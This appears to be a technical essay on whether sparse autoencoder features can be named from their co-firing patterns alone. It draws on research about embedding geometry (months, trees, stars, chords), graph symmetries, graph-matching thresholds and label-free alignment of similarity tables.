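| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying each row of the table by this pattern and adding up gives 3, 0, −3 and 0, which is three times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenmode of the table with a size of 3. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, is another eigenmode of the same size. Using these two patterns as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

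Two eigenmodes remain. One gives all four seasons the same value, so it doesn't separate them. The other, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a size of only 1. Word vectors keep the largest eigenmodes of a very similar table, so they keep the circle before the alternating pattern.

The argument for twelve months is the same. Let C(d) be the score of two months that are d months apart, and give month i the value cos(θi), where θ is 30 degrees multiplied by a whole number k. Multiplying a row of the table by this pattern gives

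Σ C(d) cos(θ(i + d)) = cos(θi) Σ C(d) cos(θd) − sin(θi) Σ C(d) sin(θd).

The last sum is zero because the month d places ahead and the month d places behind have the same score and opposite sines. The remaining term is the original pattern multiplied by a constant, so every such cosine wave is an eigenmode, and the matching sine wave is another of the same size. For k = 1, the two waves complete one cycle a year and place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores fall roughly exponentially with the interval, which makes the slowest waves the largest. The twice-yearly waves are the next largest and bend the circle into a saddle shape.

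In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the prediction on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The interval between two months alone explained 87 per cent of the variation in their scores. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle, where the theory predicts 30, and 66 degrees apart on the second, where it predicts 60. Karkada and colleagues also found the circle inside Gemma 2 2B, although their proof covers only word vectors.

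"May" needed special treatment in both studies because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main directions, and Storan and colleagues first separated its two meanings. An analyst who knows the features only by number could do neither, though a dictionary might already have separate features for the month and the verb.

### Years and places

The years 1700 to 2020 have a beginning and an end, so their vectors form an open curve, with smaller ripples from the faster waves. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. A linear readout could recover the year from the vector, and it became more precise as it used more of the waves. Karkada and colleagues fitted the readout on 60 labeled years and tested it on 60 others. Without any labels, an analyst could find the order of the years but not which end comes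 first.

Places vary in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous American states in which each score depends only on the distance between two states. Its largest eigenmodes change slowly across the map, and those from real word vectors look similar. Because the states are unevenly spaced, this comparison was made by eye and is less exact than the one for months. In Gemma, the largest eigenmode distinguished states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, and didn't reflect geography. Karkada and colleagues could recognise this because they knew the states' names, and they left that eigenmode out of the comparison.

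### The circle survives without the month pairs

If the circle came only from how often months appear together, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually left the text alone and set the score of every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to zero, as if the months were independent. Deleting the sentences would have pushed the scores below zero, because the months would then co-occur less often than chance. Word vectors of 1,000 numbers, built from the changed table of 25,000 words, still put the months on a circle in the right order.

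As with the analogies between male and female words, the information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month's row still reflects its time of year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The seasonal eigenmodes grow with the number of seasonal words, and the test changed only 144 entries, so it hardly affects them in a large vocabulary.

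Compression is essential because vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the zeros. Shorter vectors keep only the large eigenmodes, which thousands of words share, and these modes restore the missing relations between months. Similarly, features for the twelve months might form a ring even if they never fire together, as long as enough features for weather, holidays and sport fire near some months more than others.

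### Trees from co-occurrence

Nested categories give a different pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Suppose "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" each score 4 with themselves, 2 with the other word in their branch and 1 with each word in the other branch. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates animals from plants and is an eigenmode of size 4. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates birds from fish, and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates flowers from trees, each have size 2, so the broadest division comes first.

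The proof for larger trees uses a symmetry. If scores depend only on the number of steps between two words in the tree, swapping the two branches below any fork leaves the table unchanged. A pattern that is positive on one branch and negative on the other cancels out for every word outside the two branches, because such a word is equally far from both. Each fork has its own eigenmodes, and those for higher forks are at least as large because they involve more words.

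The researchers tested this on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The main eigenmodes matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled, both in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. But WordNet had already supplied the trees, and the researchers excluded words that were ambiguous among the candidates. The theory also describes average scores, and individual pairs vary a great deal.

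Dictionary features, unlike words, also have the problem of feature absorption. Where absorption hides the links between a category and its members, same-token counts might not produce a tree.

### Chords and stars

Circles and trees are examples of a more general result. A symmetry is a way of rearranging items that leaves every score unchanged, such as shifting each month forward by one. Storan and colleagues prove that if a family of words has enough symmetries to carry any word to any other, the symmetries determine which patterns can be eigenmodes, and the text determines only how large each pattern is. For months, the patterns are sine and cosine waves.

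The musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One symmetry moves every chord up by the same interval, and another is a reflection that exchanges major and minor. If both held exactly, 19 numbers would determine all 300 scores in the table. In the chorales, these 19 numbers explained 82 per cent of the variation, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

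The two largest eigenmodes put the major chords on one circle and the minor chords on another, interleaved with it. Both follow the order musicians call the circle of fifths. Each semitone moves a chord by 150 degrees, so seven semitones move it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords seven semitones apart, such as C and G, are therefore neighbours. This order reflects which chords Bach used together rather than how close they are in pitch.

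Stars are a harder case. If scores depended only on the angle between two stars in the sky, the first three coordinates would put the stars on a sphere and later ones would add finer patterns. Storan and colleagues found both the sphere and the finer patterns when they examined activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model. After they rotated the model's sphere to fit the real sky, the average cosine between an object's position on it and its true position was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

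They also looked for the sphere in 24 astronomy books and kept four in which co-occurrence followed the true positions of the stars. These four gave an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Wikipedia's 17 million words, 130 times as much text, showed no such relation because most of the names had other meanings there. Someone without a star chart could not have chosen the four books. Similarly, a few passages in the analyst's ten million tokens might contain a clear shape that is lost in the counts for the whole record.

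### From words to dictionary features

All of these studies started with a chosen family of words, each with its own row in the table. In a dictionary, the family is unknown and one curve may be split among many features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs divide up curves in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, including those for days, colours, temperatures and years. A few features could in principle cover a whole curve, all firing at every point with different strengths. In practice, the SAEs used more features than necessary, and many fired on only a stretch of the curve, much like place cells. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests that this happens because an SAE can slightly reduce its training loss by "tiling" a curve with many features that each fire less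 often.

The nerve theorem might let an analyst recover the curve directly, but it requires the stretches to overlap, and some do not. If the features for the seven days of the week never fire on the same token, the complex is seven separate points with no ring. Counting over longer passages restores the links, but they then show which days people mention together. Other features break the condition that fields be convex. On the curve for years, most SAEs had features that fired once every ten years, following the last digit. Such a feature has many separate fields, whereas Curto and Itskov's method still worked when a small share of cells had two.

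Bhalla and colleagues therefore did not look for holes. They first tried to find which features belong to the same curve, using the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each combination of firings a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features once the others are taken into account, so two features that fire together only because both accompany a third should have a coupling near zero. Features that cover a curve jointly have positive couplings, and those that divide it into separate stretches have negative ones. Bhalla and colleagues group features with strong couplings of either sign, which means that seven day features could end up together precisely because they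 exclude each other.

On artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, the groups matched the true ones. In the language model, Bhalla and colleagues ran a small test comparing several measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three families most clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions did not separate them. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one that the researchers had not been looking for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements.

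Finding a group of features does not by itself reveal the group's shape. For the days and colours, the clearest pictures came from projecting the activations onto the features' decoder directions, but the analyst has neither the activations nor the directions. Using the firing strengths as coordinates reproduced the shapes less faithfully. Bhalla and colleagues also call recovery from existing SAEs "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to a mixture of things and blur the co-firing signal.

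### A ring is not yet a calendar

Each method recovers part of a structure, and in each case the researchers supplied its subject from elsewhere.

| Items | What the relations recover | What the researchers already knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated place cells | Holes and relative distances | The cells respond to positions on a flat floor |
| Months | Cyclic order | Which words are months |
| Years | Order along a line | Which words are years, and some of their dates |
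| WordNet words | Nested divisions, broadest first | The words and their tree |
| Stars | Positions on a sphere, up to rotation | The names and the true sky |
| Dictionary features | Groups that share a curve | The decoder directions and the text |

Suppose the analyst finds that feature 4,071 is one of twelve features in a ring. The features could be the months or the twelve major chords, which also form a ring. They could also be the hours on a clock face, if the hours' scores depended only on the interval between them. How quickly the scores fall with distance might help the analyst choose between these, but only if the analyst already knew how quickly they fall for months and for chords. Even if the analyst knew that the ring was a calendar, feature 4,071 could be any month, and the months could run in either direction. A flat surface is just as ambiguous, since Curto and Itskov's map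 would look the same if the cells had responded to two properties of a sound, such as pitch and loudness, instead of two directions across a floor.

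## When does co-firing leave features interchangeable?

Suppose the analyst knows that feature 4,071 belongs to a ring of twelve features, and that the ring represents the months of the year. The co-activation counts can help identify the feature's month only if they would be different with the months assigned to other positions in the ring.

### Relabellings that leave no trace

Let C be the co-activation matrix. Its entry for features i and j is the number of tokens on which both fire, and its diagonal entry for i is the number on which i fires at all. A relabelling is a permutation π that moves the feature in column i to column π(i). If P is the same permutation written as a matrix of zeros and ones, the relabelled matrix is PCPᵀ, which has the same entries in a new order. Nobody can detect the relabelling from the matrix if

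C = PCPᵀ,

which means that the entry for i and j always equals the entry for π(i) and π(j). Mathematicians call such a permutation an automorphism. In the table of four seasons, for example, swapping spring with autumn changes nothing, because both score 1 with winter and 1 with summer. Swapping only winter with spring does change the table. Combining two automorphisms or reversing one gives another automorphism, so together they form a group.

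A short proof shows that no method can tell apart two features that an automorphism swaps, if it uses C alone. Let f(C, i) be the label that the method gives to the feature in column i. Column numbers are arbitrary, so moving a feature to another column should not change its label:

f(PCPᵀ, π(i)) = f(C, i).

If π is an automorphism, PCPᵀ is just C, and therefore

f(C, π(i)) = f(C, i).

Both features get the same label, so if they differ in meaning, at least one label is wrong. The proof covers any method that starts from the matrix C, including PMI scores, eigenmodes, clustering and neural networks trained on it. A method that guesses at random might give the two features different labels, but each label would be as likely for one feature as for the other.

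### Twelve months and 24 orderings

If co-firing depends only on the interval between two months, moving every month forward by one is an automorphism, and so is reversing the calendar. The twelve possible shifts, each with or without reversal, give 24 automorphisms. There are no others as long as neighbouring months have a score that no other pairs share, because an automorphism must then keep neighbours together. January can go in any of twelve places and February on either side of it, and those two choices determine where the other months go.

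Twelve features can be assigned to twelve months in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and 24 of these fit the matrix equally well. Identifying the correct assignment takes log₂(12!) = 28.8 bits of information without the matrix and 4.6 bits with it. The matrix therefore supplies about 24 bits to an analyst who already knows that the features are the months and how their scores depend on the interval. But it supplies none of the 3.6 bits (log₂ 12) needed to identify which month feature 4,071 represents, because each month is matched to that feature in exactly two of the 24 remaining assignments and so is as likely as it was at the start. Learning that the feature is March would leave only two assignments, one for each direction around the year.

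Storan and colleagues call a family like this a torsor, or "a group that has forgotten its identity element". The months can stand for the numbers 0 to 11 once someone chooses a first month, but the statistics give no reason to choose one month over another. Bach's chords have a similar ambiguity between major and minor. Letting the scores among major chords differ from those among minor chords raised the explained variation only from 82.2 to 83.0 per cent, so these scores contain little evidence of which circle is the major one.

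In real text the symmetry is only approximate. In Storan and colleagues' Wikipedia counts, the two eigenmodes that form the yearly circle had sizes of 2.17 and 1.59. Exact symmetry would have made them equal. The real matrix probably has no automorphisms, and the small differences between months might be enough to tell the months apart.

### What breaks a symmetry

Differences in firing rate are the simplest way to tell features apart, because an automorphism can only swap features that fire equally often. "May" occurs 19,115 times in the Wikipedia text, about six times as often as any other month, mostly as a verb. After Storan and colleagues removed most uses of the verb, the months' counts still ranged from 2,771 to 3,650. PMI scores between features leave out these firing rates, so the diagonal of C is worth keeping too.

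Groups of three can break symmetries that pairs leave intact. Here is a record of seven tokens:

| Features that fire | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 together | 1 |
| 4 with 1, 4 with 2, 4 with 3 | 1 each |
| 1 alone, 2 alone, 3 alone | 1 each |

Every feature fires three times and every pair fires together once, so all 24 relabellings of the four features are automorphisms of C. But only feature 4 is missing from the triple, so an analyst who also counts triples can single it out. That leaves the six relabellings of the other three features.

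Triples could also distinguish the two directions of the calendar. January, February and April are separated by gaps of one month and then two, while January, March and April have the same gaps in the opposite order. If passages mentioned the first kind of triple more often than the second, whatever the starting month, reversing the calendar would change the co-firing pattern. Pairs can't show this, because a pair has only one gap. The order of firing could also reveal the direction, if writers usually mention months in calendar order. If both kinds of evidence depended only on the intervals between months, neither would show where the year starts.

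Links to features outside the family can also fix the starting point. Suppose a skiing feature fires with the features for December, January and February, and a beach feature fires with those for June, July and August. If each is linked equally to its three months, only four of the 24 automorphisms remain. One of them moves every month by six and swaps skiing with beaches. Adding an Easter feature linked only to March and April leaves only the automorphism that changes nothing, so every month has a unique position.

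The outside links must be uneven to have this effect. Karkada and colleagues analyse a model vocabulary in which seasonal words peak at times spread evenly through the year. The PMI of any two words then depends only on how far apart their peaks are, so shifting every peak by the same amount would leave the PMI table unchanged. Karkada and colleagues can rebuild the circle of months from seasonal words, but if those words' peaks were spread this evenly, no one could use them to tell where the circle starts.

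### Why large networks usually have no symmetry

With thousands of features, swapping some of them is very unlikely to leave every co-firing pattern the same. Erdős and Rényi proved this for random networks in *Asymmetric Graphs* (1963). If a coin toss decides whether to link each pair of n points, the chance that the network has an automorphism (a rearrangement of the points that preserves all the links), other than leaving every point in place, falls to zero as n grows. Making most such networks symmetric requires adding or removing nearly n/2 links.

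The figure of n/2 comes from the easiest case, making two points interchangeable. To be interchangeable, they must have the same links to all the other points. In a network of 4,096 points, two points typically differ in their links to about half of the other 4,094, so making them match takes about 2,047 changes.

Sparser networks are also asymmetric, up to a limit. *Robustness of graph properties* (2016) gives a theorem that requires the chance of a link to exceed (log n)/n by a fixed proportion, where n is the number of points. For 4,096 points, that is an average of more than about eight links per point. Much below that level, some points usually have no links, and any two of those are interchangeable. Discarding weak links, as Clarke and colleagues did, can create this problem. If the seven points of their weekday star were linked only to its centre, with equal strength, the days could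 be assigned to those points in 7! = 5,040 indistinguishable ways.

In almost all large random networks where a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked, three counts are enough to tell every point apart. *Canonization of a random graph by two matrix-vector multiplications* (2023) counts the walks of one, two and three steps that start from each point. The number of one-step walks is the number of neighbours, and the number of two-step walks is the total number of neighbours that those neighbours have. These first two counts alone are not enough to distinguish every point.

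This method fails if every point has the same number of links, because the walk counts are then all equal. Colour refinement gives two points different colours if their neighbours' colours differ, and repeats this until nothing changes. It also fails on these networks if every point starts with the same colour. But *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (2026) proves that in most large networks of this kind, any initial difference in colour eventually gives every point its own colour, provided the number of links per point also grows with the network. One distinctive feature could therefore help to identify thousands of others. The ring of months is too symmetrical for this, because February and December still share a colour after January gets its own.

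Measured networks are less random. In *On Automorphism Groups of Networks*, MacArthur, Sánchez-García and Anderson (2007) found automorphisms in all eight that they examined. The United States power grid, with 4,941 points and 6,594 links, has about 5 × 10¹⁵². The grid is well below the density at which a random network becomes asymmetric, but a network of gene interactions in human B cells, with 5,930 points and an average of 22 links each, still has about 6 × 10¹³ automorphisms.

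These numbers are so large because they are the product of many small, independent choices. The B-cell network has 36 places with two interchangeable arrangements each, two places with six and one with 24. Such symmetries often arise where identical branches hang from the same point. *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (2018) similarly finds that real networks typically have a core of points that no automorphism moves, with many small symmetric groups attached.

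MacArthur and colleagues ignored link strengths, whereas a co-activation matrix has a count for every pair of features. Two features that each fire thousands of times are unlikely to have the same counts with all 4,094 other features. Features that never fire are the clearest exceptions, since they are all interchangeable. Features that fire only once or twice may also have exact duplicates.

### When noise hides a position

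A feature's unique position is useful only if it would reappear in another sample of text, because random variation makes almost every pair of features look slightly different. *Hardness of robust graph isomorphism, Lasserre gaps, and asymmetry of random graphs* (2014) gives some reassurance by proving that in a random network, any rearrangement that preserves nearly all the links must leave nearly all the points in place.

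Graph-matching theory shows how much agreement between samples is enough. Wu, Xu and Yu (2021), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, consider two tables of scores for the same n items, with the items of one table in an unknown order. The scores are random numbers from a normal distribution, and the two scores for the same pair of items have a correlation of ρ. For large n, the critical value is

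ρ² = 4 (log n) / n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Just above it, the best method almost certainly recovers the whole order. Just below it, no method can match even a small fixed share of the items. For 4,096 items, the critical correlation is only about 0.09.

The threshold makes sense if we count information. Specifying an order for n items takes about n log n units of information. There are about n²/2 pairs, and when ρ is small, each provides about ρ²/2 units, for a total of about n²ρ²/4. Setting the two totals equal gives the threshold formula. Large dictionaries have an advantage because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features.

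Real co-firing is less favourable than this. The calculation treats every pair as independent evidence, but the scores of a ring or a tree repeat the same few values, and many features in the same cluster have similar neighbours. The theorem also assumes that someone can find the best of 4,096! possible orders, which may be impractical even when the data contain enough information. For networks whose links are either present or absent, Wu and colleagues identify cases where it is impossible to recover the whole order even though the links common to both networks have no symmetries (automorphisms).

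The analyst could test this without seeing any text by splitting the record in half, computing C for each half, shuffling the columns of one, and trying to match the features again using only their relations. A feature that repeatedly fails to match itself has no reliable position, even if its counts are unique in the full record.

### If features fired independently

The test would fail almost completely for a dictionary whose features fired independently. If features i and j fire on shares pᵢ and pⱼ of N tokens, the expected number of joint firings is Npᵢpⱼ. Triples and larger groups follow the same rule, so the firing rates determine all the co-firing counts, apart from noise. Every PMI is zero apart from that noise, and any two features with the same rate are statistically interchangeable. If a feature for Arabic script and one for tax law had the same rate, swapping their columns would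 be undetectable. If all 4,096 features had the same rate, any relabelling would be undetectable.

But independence also makes a good dictionary easier to learn. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tested an SAE with a single feature on artificial data with two true features, which were present on 25 and 20 per cent of inputs. When the two were independent, the SAE learned the more common one without interference from the other. Correlation between features breaks SAEs that have too few features of their own, and it also caused the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. The correlations that the analyst wants to use as evidence are therefore a common cause of errors in the dictionary.

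The conflict is only partial, because Chen and colleagues' proof allows some co-firing well above chance. Real features are also far from independent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial data for testing SAEs, includes adjustable correlations and hierarchies on the assumption that concepts that occur together in data will fire together in a network. Li and colleagues' clusters and Peng and colleagues' pairs of general and specific features support this assumption.

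However, features can also be dependent for reasons unrelated to their meaning. If an SAE always fires exactly 32 of its 4,096 features, they can't be fully independent, because each feature that fires takes one of the 32 places. If the features were otherwise random and equally common, every pair would fire together about 3 per cent less often than if they were independent. This reduction would be the same for every pair, so it wouldn't help distinguish the features.

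Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that features in larger dictionaries might come closer to firing independently on single tokens. They could still be dependent over longer passages, because text stays on a subject for many tokens. Features for goalkeepers and penalties, for example, could fire independently on each token, given the subject, and still cluster in the same blocks of text. To remove the evidence from this clustering too, a dictionary would need features that don't follow the subject of the text, which would make them less useful for understanding the model.

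### A unique position is not a name

Even if every symmetry is broken, the analyst can only tell the features apart, not what each one represents. Suppose one feature in the ring fires six times as often as the other eleven. It could well be "May", but to conclude that, the analyst must know that "may" is also a common English verb. Similarly, the kinks in the curve of years at the two world wars are much closer to 2020 than to 1700, so the two ends can be told apart, but someone who had never heard of the wars could not tell which end was more recent.

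Removing the automorphisms makes it possible for a method to give different features different labels. It doesn't determine which labels are correct, because a firing record contains no labels to begin with. The same matrix could come from a different model reading about a different subject, as with chess and bishops or goalkeepers and penalties, whose counts were identical. This would remain true if the matrix had no symmetry at all. (In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem for the view that science reveals only the structure of the world.)

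Similarly, a person's pattern of contacts in an anonymous social network may be unique, but the pattern alone doesn't reveal who the person is. The attack in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) needs a second network in which the people are known. It first finds a small group who appear in both networks, such as several people who are all connected to each other, by comparing how many contacts each person has and how many each pair shares. It then follows their connections to match more people, until it has identified a large part of the anonymous network.

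## Can features be named by matching them to a labelled system?

The attack on anonymous social networks gets its names from a second network whose members are known. Dictionary features could be named in a similar way by matching them to a reference system, meaning a set of items with known meanings and measurable relations. This could be another model's dictionary that people have already labelled from text, or a table of how often ordinary words occur together. If feature 4,071 relates to other features as "Tuesday" relates to other words, the analyst could name it without seeing any text on which it fires.

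This matching would be label-free because the analyst would not know which feature goes with which word. Researchers have tried label-free matching with handwritten digits, colours, photographs and words. Their results range from perfect to no better than chance, and depend heavily on how they chose the items.

### Finding the best pairing

A case with four items is small enough to solve by hand. The first table shows how similarly four features fire, and the second shows how similarly four words occur in text. In both tables, each item's similarity to itself is 10.

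| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Feature 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Feature 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

| | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | "boat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cat" | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| "dog" | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| "car" | 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| "boat" | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Features 2 and 4 have the strongest link, so they are probably "cat" and "dog", which leaves "car" and "boat" for features 1 and 3. The strongest link between an animal and a vehicle is between "dog" and "car". Among the features, the corresponding link is between 4 and 1, so feature 4 is probably "dog" and feature 1 "car".

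To do this systematically, let X(i, j) be the similarity of features i and j, let Y hold the similarities of the words, and let π(i) be the word that goes with feature i. The cost of a pairing is

Σ [X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j))]²,

where the sum counts each pair of features once. These are the costs of the four pairings that treat features 2 and 4 as the animals:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Cost |
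| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "car" | "cat" | "boat" | "dog" | 3 |
| "boat" | "cat" | "car" | "dog" | 11 |
| "car" | "dog" | "boat" | "cat" | 17 |
| "boat" | "dog" | "car" | "cat" | 21 |

The other 20 pairings all cost 21 or more, so the guess was right.

Finding the pairing with the lowest sum is called a quadratic assignment problem, because each term depends on two assignments. The number of possible pairings grows from 24 for four items to 3,628,800 for ten, and exact methods soon become impractical. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers designed a solver in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) that found the provably best pairing for up to 40 items. The solver's running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so 4,096 features would take about 11 billion times as long as 40.

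Gromov-Wasserstein transport makes the search easier by allowing partial matches. Let T(i, j) be the share of feature i that goes to word j, with the shares for each feature and for each word adding up to 1. The cost becomes

½ Σ [X(i, k) − Y(j, l)]² T(i, j) T(k, l),

where the sum runs over all features i and k and all words j and l. If every share is 0 or 1, this is the same cost as before. But a computer can now start from a rough guess and adjust the shares a little at a time, lowering the cost at each step.

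This can end at the wrong answer. Suppose the search has reached the second pairing in the table, which swaps "car" and "boat" and has a cost of 11. It could get to the correct pairing by gradually swapping them back. But halfway there, features 1 and 3 would each be half "car" and half "boat", and the cost would be 27, so a method that only accepts improvements would never take this route.

Researchers therefore start from many different guesses and keep the best-scoring result. When Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers compared solvers on a problem with ten items, a Gromov-Wasserstein solver got 33.5 per cent of the pairs right and never found the best-scoring pairing. Two solvers that always found it got every pair right. Size alone doesn't rule out the approximate approach, because *A Unified Dual Method for Matching Problems* (2026) applies Gromov-Wasserstein matching to the 20,000 most frequent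 words of different languages, more items than the analyst has. But completing the calculation doesn't guarantee that the pairs are right.

A random pairing matches one item correctly on average, however many items there are. The chance level is therefore 10 per cent for ten items and 0.024 per cent for 4,096.

### Naming the output units of small networks

The clearest success comes from small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025), each network has ten output units, one for each digit, and 50 weights lead into each unit. Lässig shuffled the units in ten test networks and made a table for each network of the cosine between every two units' weights. For a reference, Lässig averaged the same table over five other networks in which the digit for each unit was known. For each test network, Lässig then tried all 3,628,800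 ways of matching units to digits and kept the one that brought the network's table closest to the reference.

Matching gave every output unit the right digit when the networks had been trained with dropout, which randomly silences some units at each training step. It was right for 38 per cent of units after standard training and 12 per cent with no training, close to the chance level of 10 per cent. Both kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so good performance does not guarantee that a network's internal relations will identify its parts. Lässig suggests that dropout makes similar digits share more of their incoming weights, which gives each digit a more distinctive set of similarities.

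Accuracy relative to chance also rose steadily as Lässig included more units. With only two, the method did no better than guessing, because a single similarity is the same in both directions. In a separate test, a small network learned to name units from 800 labelled examples of digit recognisers. It did much worse when it received only a unit's similarities to the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. An analyst who looked only at feature 4,071's list of neighbours would likewise be ignoring how those neighbours relate to each other.

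The matching relied on a great deal of prior knowledge, because the reference came from labelled networks that had learned the same task from the same images. Lässig treats this knowledge as context and measures how much uncertainty about a unit's meaning remains given both the context and the relations. For the dropout networks, none remained. Without the context, the uncertainty could be much larger, although Lässig argues that some of the context can also be inferred from the relations. A classifier trained on the relations could tell whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3 per cent for standard ones. But the classifier only had to choose between two known data sets, and a language model's features could represent almost anything.

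The similarities also came from weights, which the analyst does not have. Output units with similar weights tend to respond to the same images, so the result might hold for firing patterns too, but Lässig leaves correlations in activity to future work.

### Ninety-three colours

Colours are a harder case because there are more of them and many are nearly alike. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, showed pairs drawn from 93 colours to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, and asked them to rate how different the two colours looked. Each person rated at most 162 pairs, too few to fill a table of all pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people into one table and matched it to a table pooled from 128 others. They ran a Gromov-Wasserstein method from 200 starting points, kept the matching that left the smallest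 difference between the tables, and repeated the procedure for 20 random choices of people.

The method matched 51 per cent of the colours correctly on average between two groups with typical vision, compared with 1.1 per cent expected by chance. The right colour was among the top five candidates 94 per cent of the time. The method matched 57 per cent between two colour-blind groups, but only 3.8 per cent between a colour-blind group and a group with typical vision. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had trouble telling red from green, and these colours lie close together in their table.

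An analyst could notice a sign of this failure without labels, because even the best-fitting pairing between the two populations fit consistently worse than the best-fitting pairing within either. An unusually poor fit would be a reason to distrust the names, but the analyst would first need some successful matches to know what fit is usual.

The same 93 colours also show why broad similarity between two tables isn't enough. An earlier study, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023), compared the average ratings of people with typical vision to several other tables, including two from language models that rated the colours from their numerical codes and two from standard colour spaces, which give each colour three coordinates.

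| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation between the tables | Colours matched correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The LAB table correlates better with human ratings than the GPT-3.5 table does, but matches fewer colours. For 93 items with random scores, the threshold formula of Wu, Xu and Yu gives a critical correlation of about 0.44. Every comparison in the table exceeds this, but only the one with GPT-4 succeeds. Colours violate the formula's assumptions because neighbouring shades have almost the same relations to everything else, and colour-blind people disagree systematically with others. Features in the same cluster are likely to cause similar problems. The analyst couldn't compute these correlations anyway, because that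 requires knowing the correct pairing.

### Concepts in photographs and text

In both sets of colour comparisons, the two tables covered the same items, and the relations came from direct ratings or coordinates. The analyst has only co-occurrence. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, used data more like the analyst's. They counted which kinds of object appeared together in about 9 million photographs, much as the analyst counts which features fire on the same token. They turned these counts into vectors with GloVe, a method related to word2vec, and compared them with GloVe vectors for words in text. They used the concepts that had one-word names in both collections.

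Roads and Love generated pairings with known numbers of errors, up to 10,000 pairings for each number, and measured how well the similarities in the two systems agreed under each pairing. They did not search for the best pairing. For label-free matching to work, agreement should be higher for pairings with fewer errors. The rank correlation between accuracy and agreement was only 0.16 with ten concepts, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. With more concepts, each one has more relations to the others, which make it easier to tell apart.

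Even so, a wrong pairing can produce better agreement than the right one. If foxes appear in photographs roughly as rabbits appear in text, and vice versa, the best-scoring pairing will swap them. Roads and Love measured how rare such misleading pairings are on a scale from 0, where every wrong pairing is misleading, to 1, where none is. Text and photographs scored 0.50 with ten concepts and 0.945 with 59. Adding a third system, based on which sounds occur in the same audio clips, raised these scores to 0.61 and 0.954. But 59 concepts have about 10⁸⁰ possible pairings, so a score of 0.95 still allows an enormous number of misleading ones.

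When a label is wrong, it is at least likely to be a related one. Exchanging two fruits, two birds or two musical instruments lowered the agreement by 0.16 per cent on average, while exchanging items from different groups lowered it by 1.31 per cent. By the same logic, a feature for Tuesday is much more likely to be labelled "Wednesday" than "violin". But because exchanging related items lowers the agreement so little, a little noise could cause many of these errors.

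People or image-recognition software had already identified the objects in the photographs, so the vectors describe relations between known categories with clear boundaries. But dictionary features can be absorbed, merged or split, and then they have no exact counterpart in a list of words.

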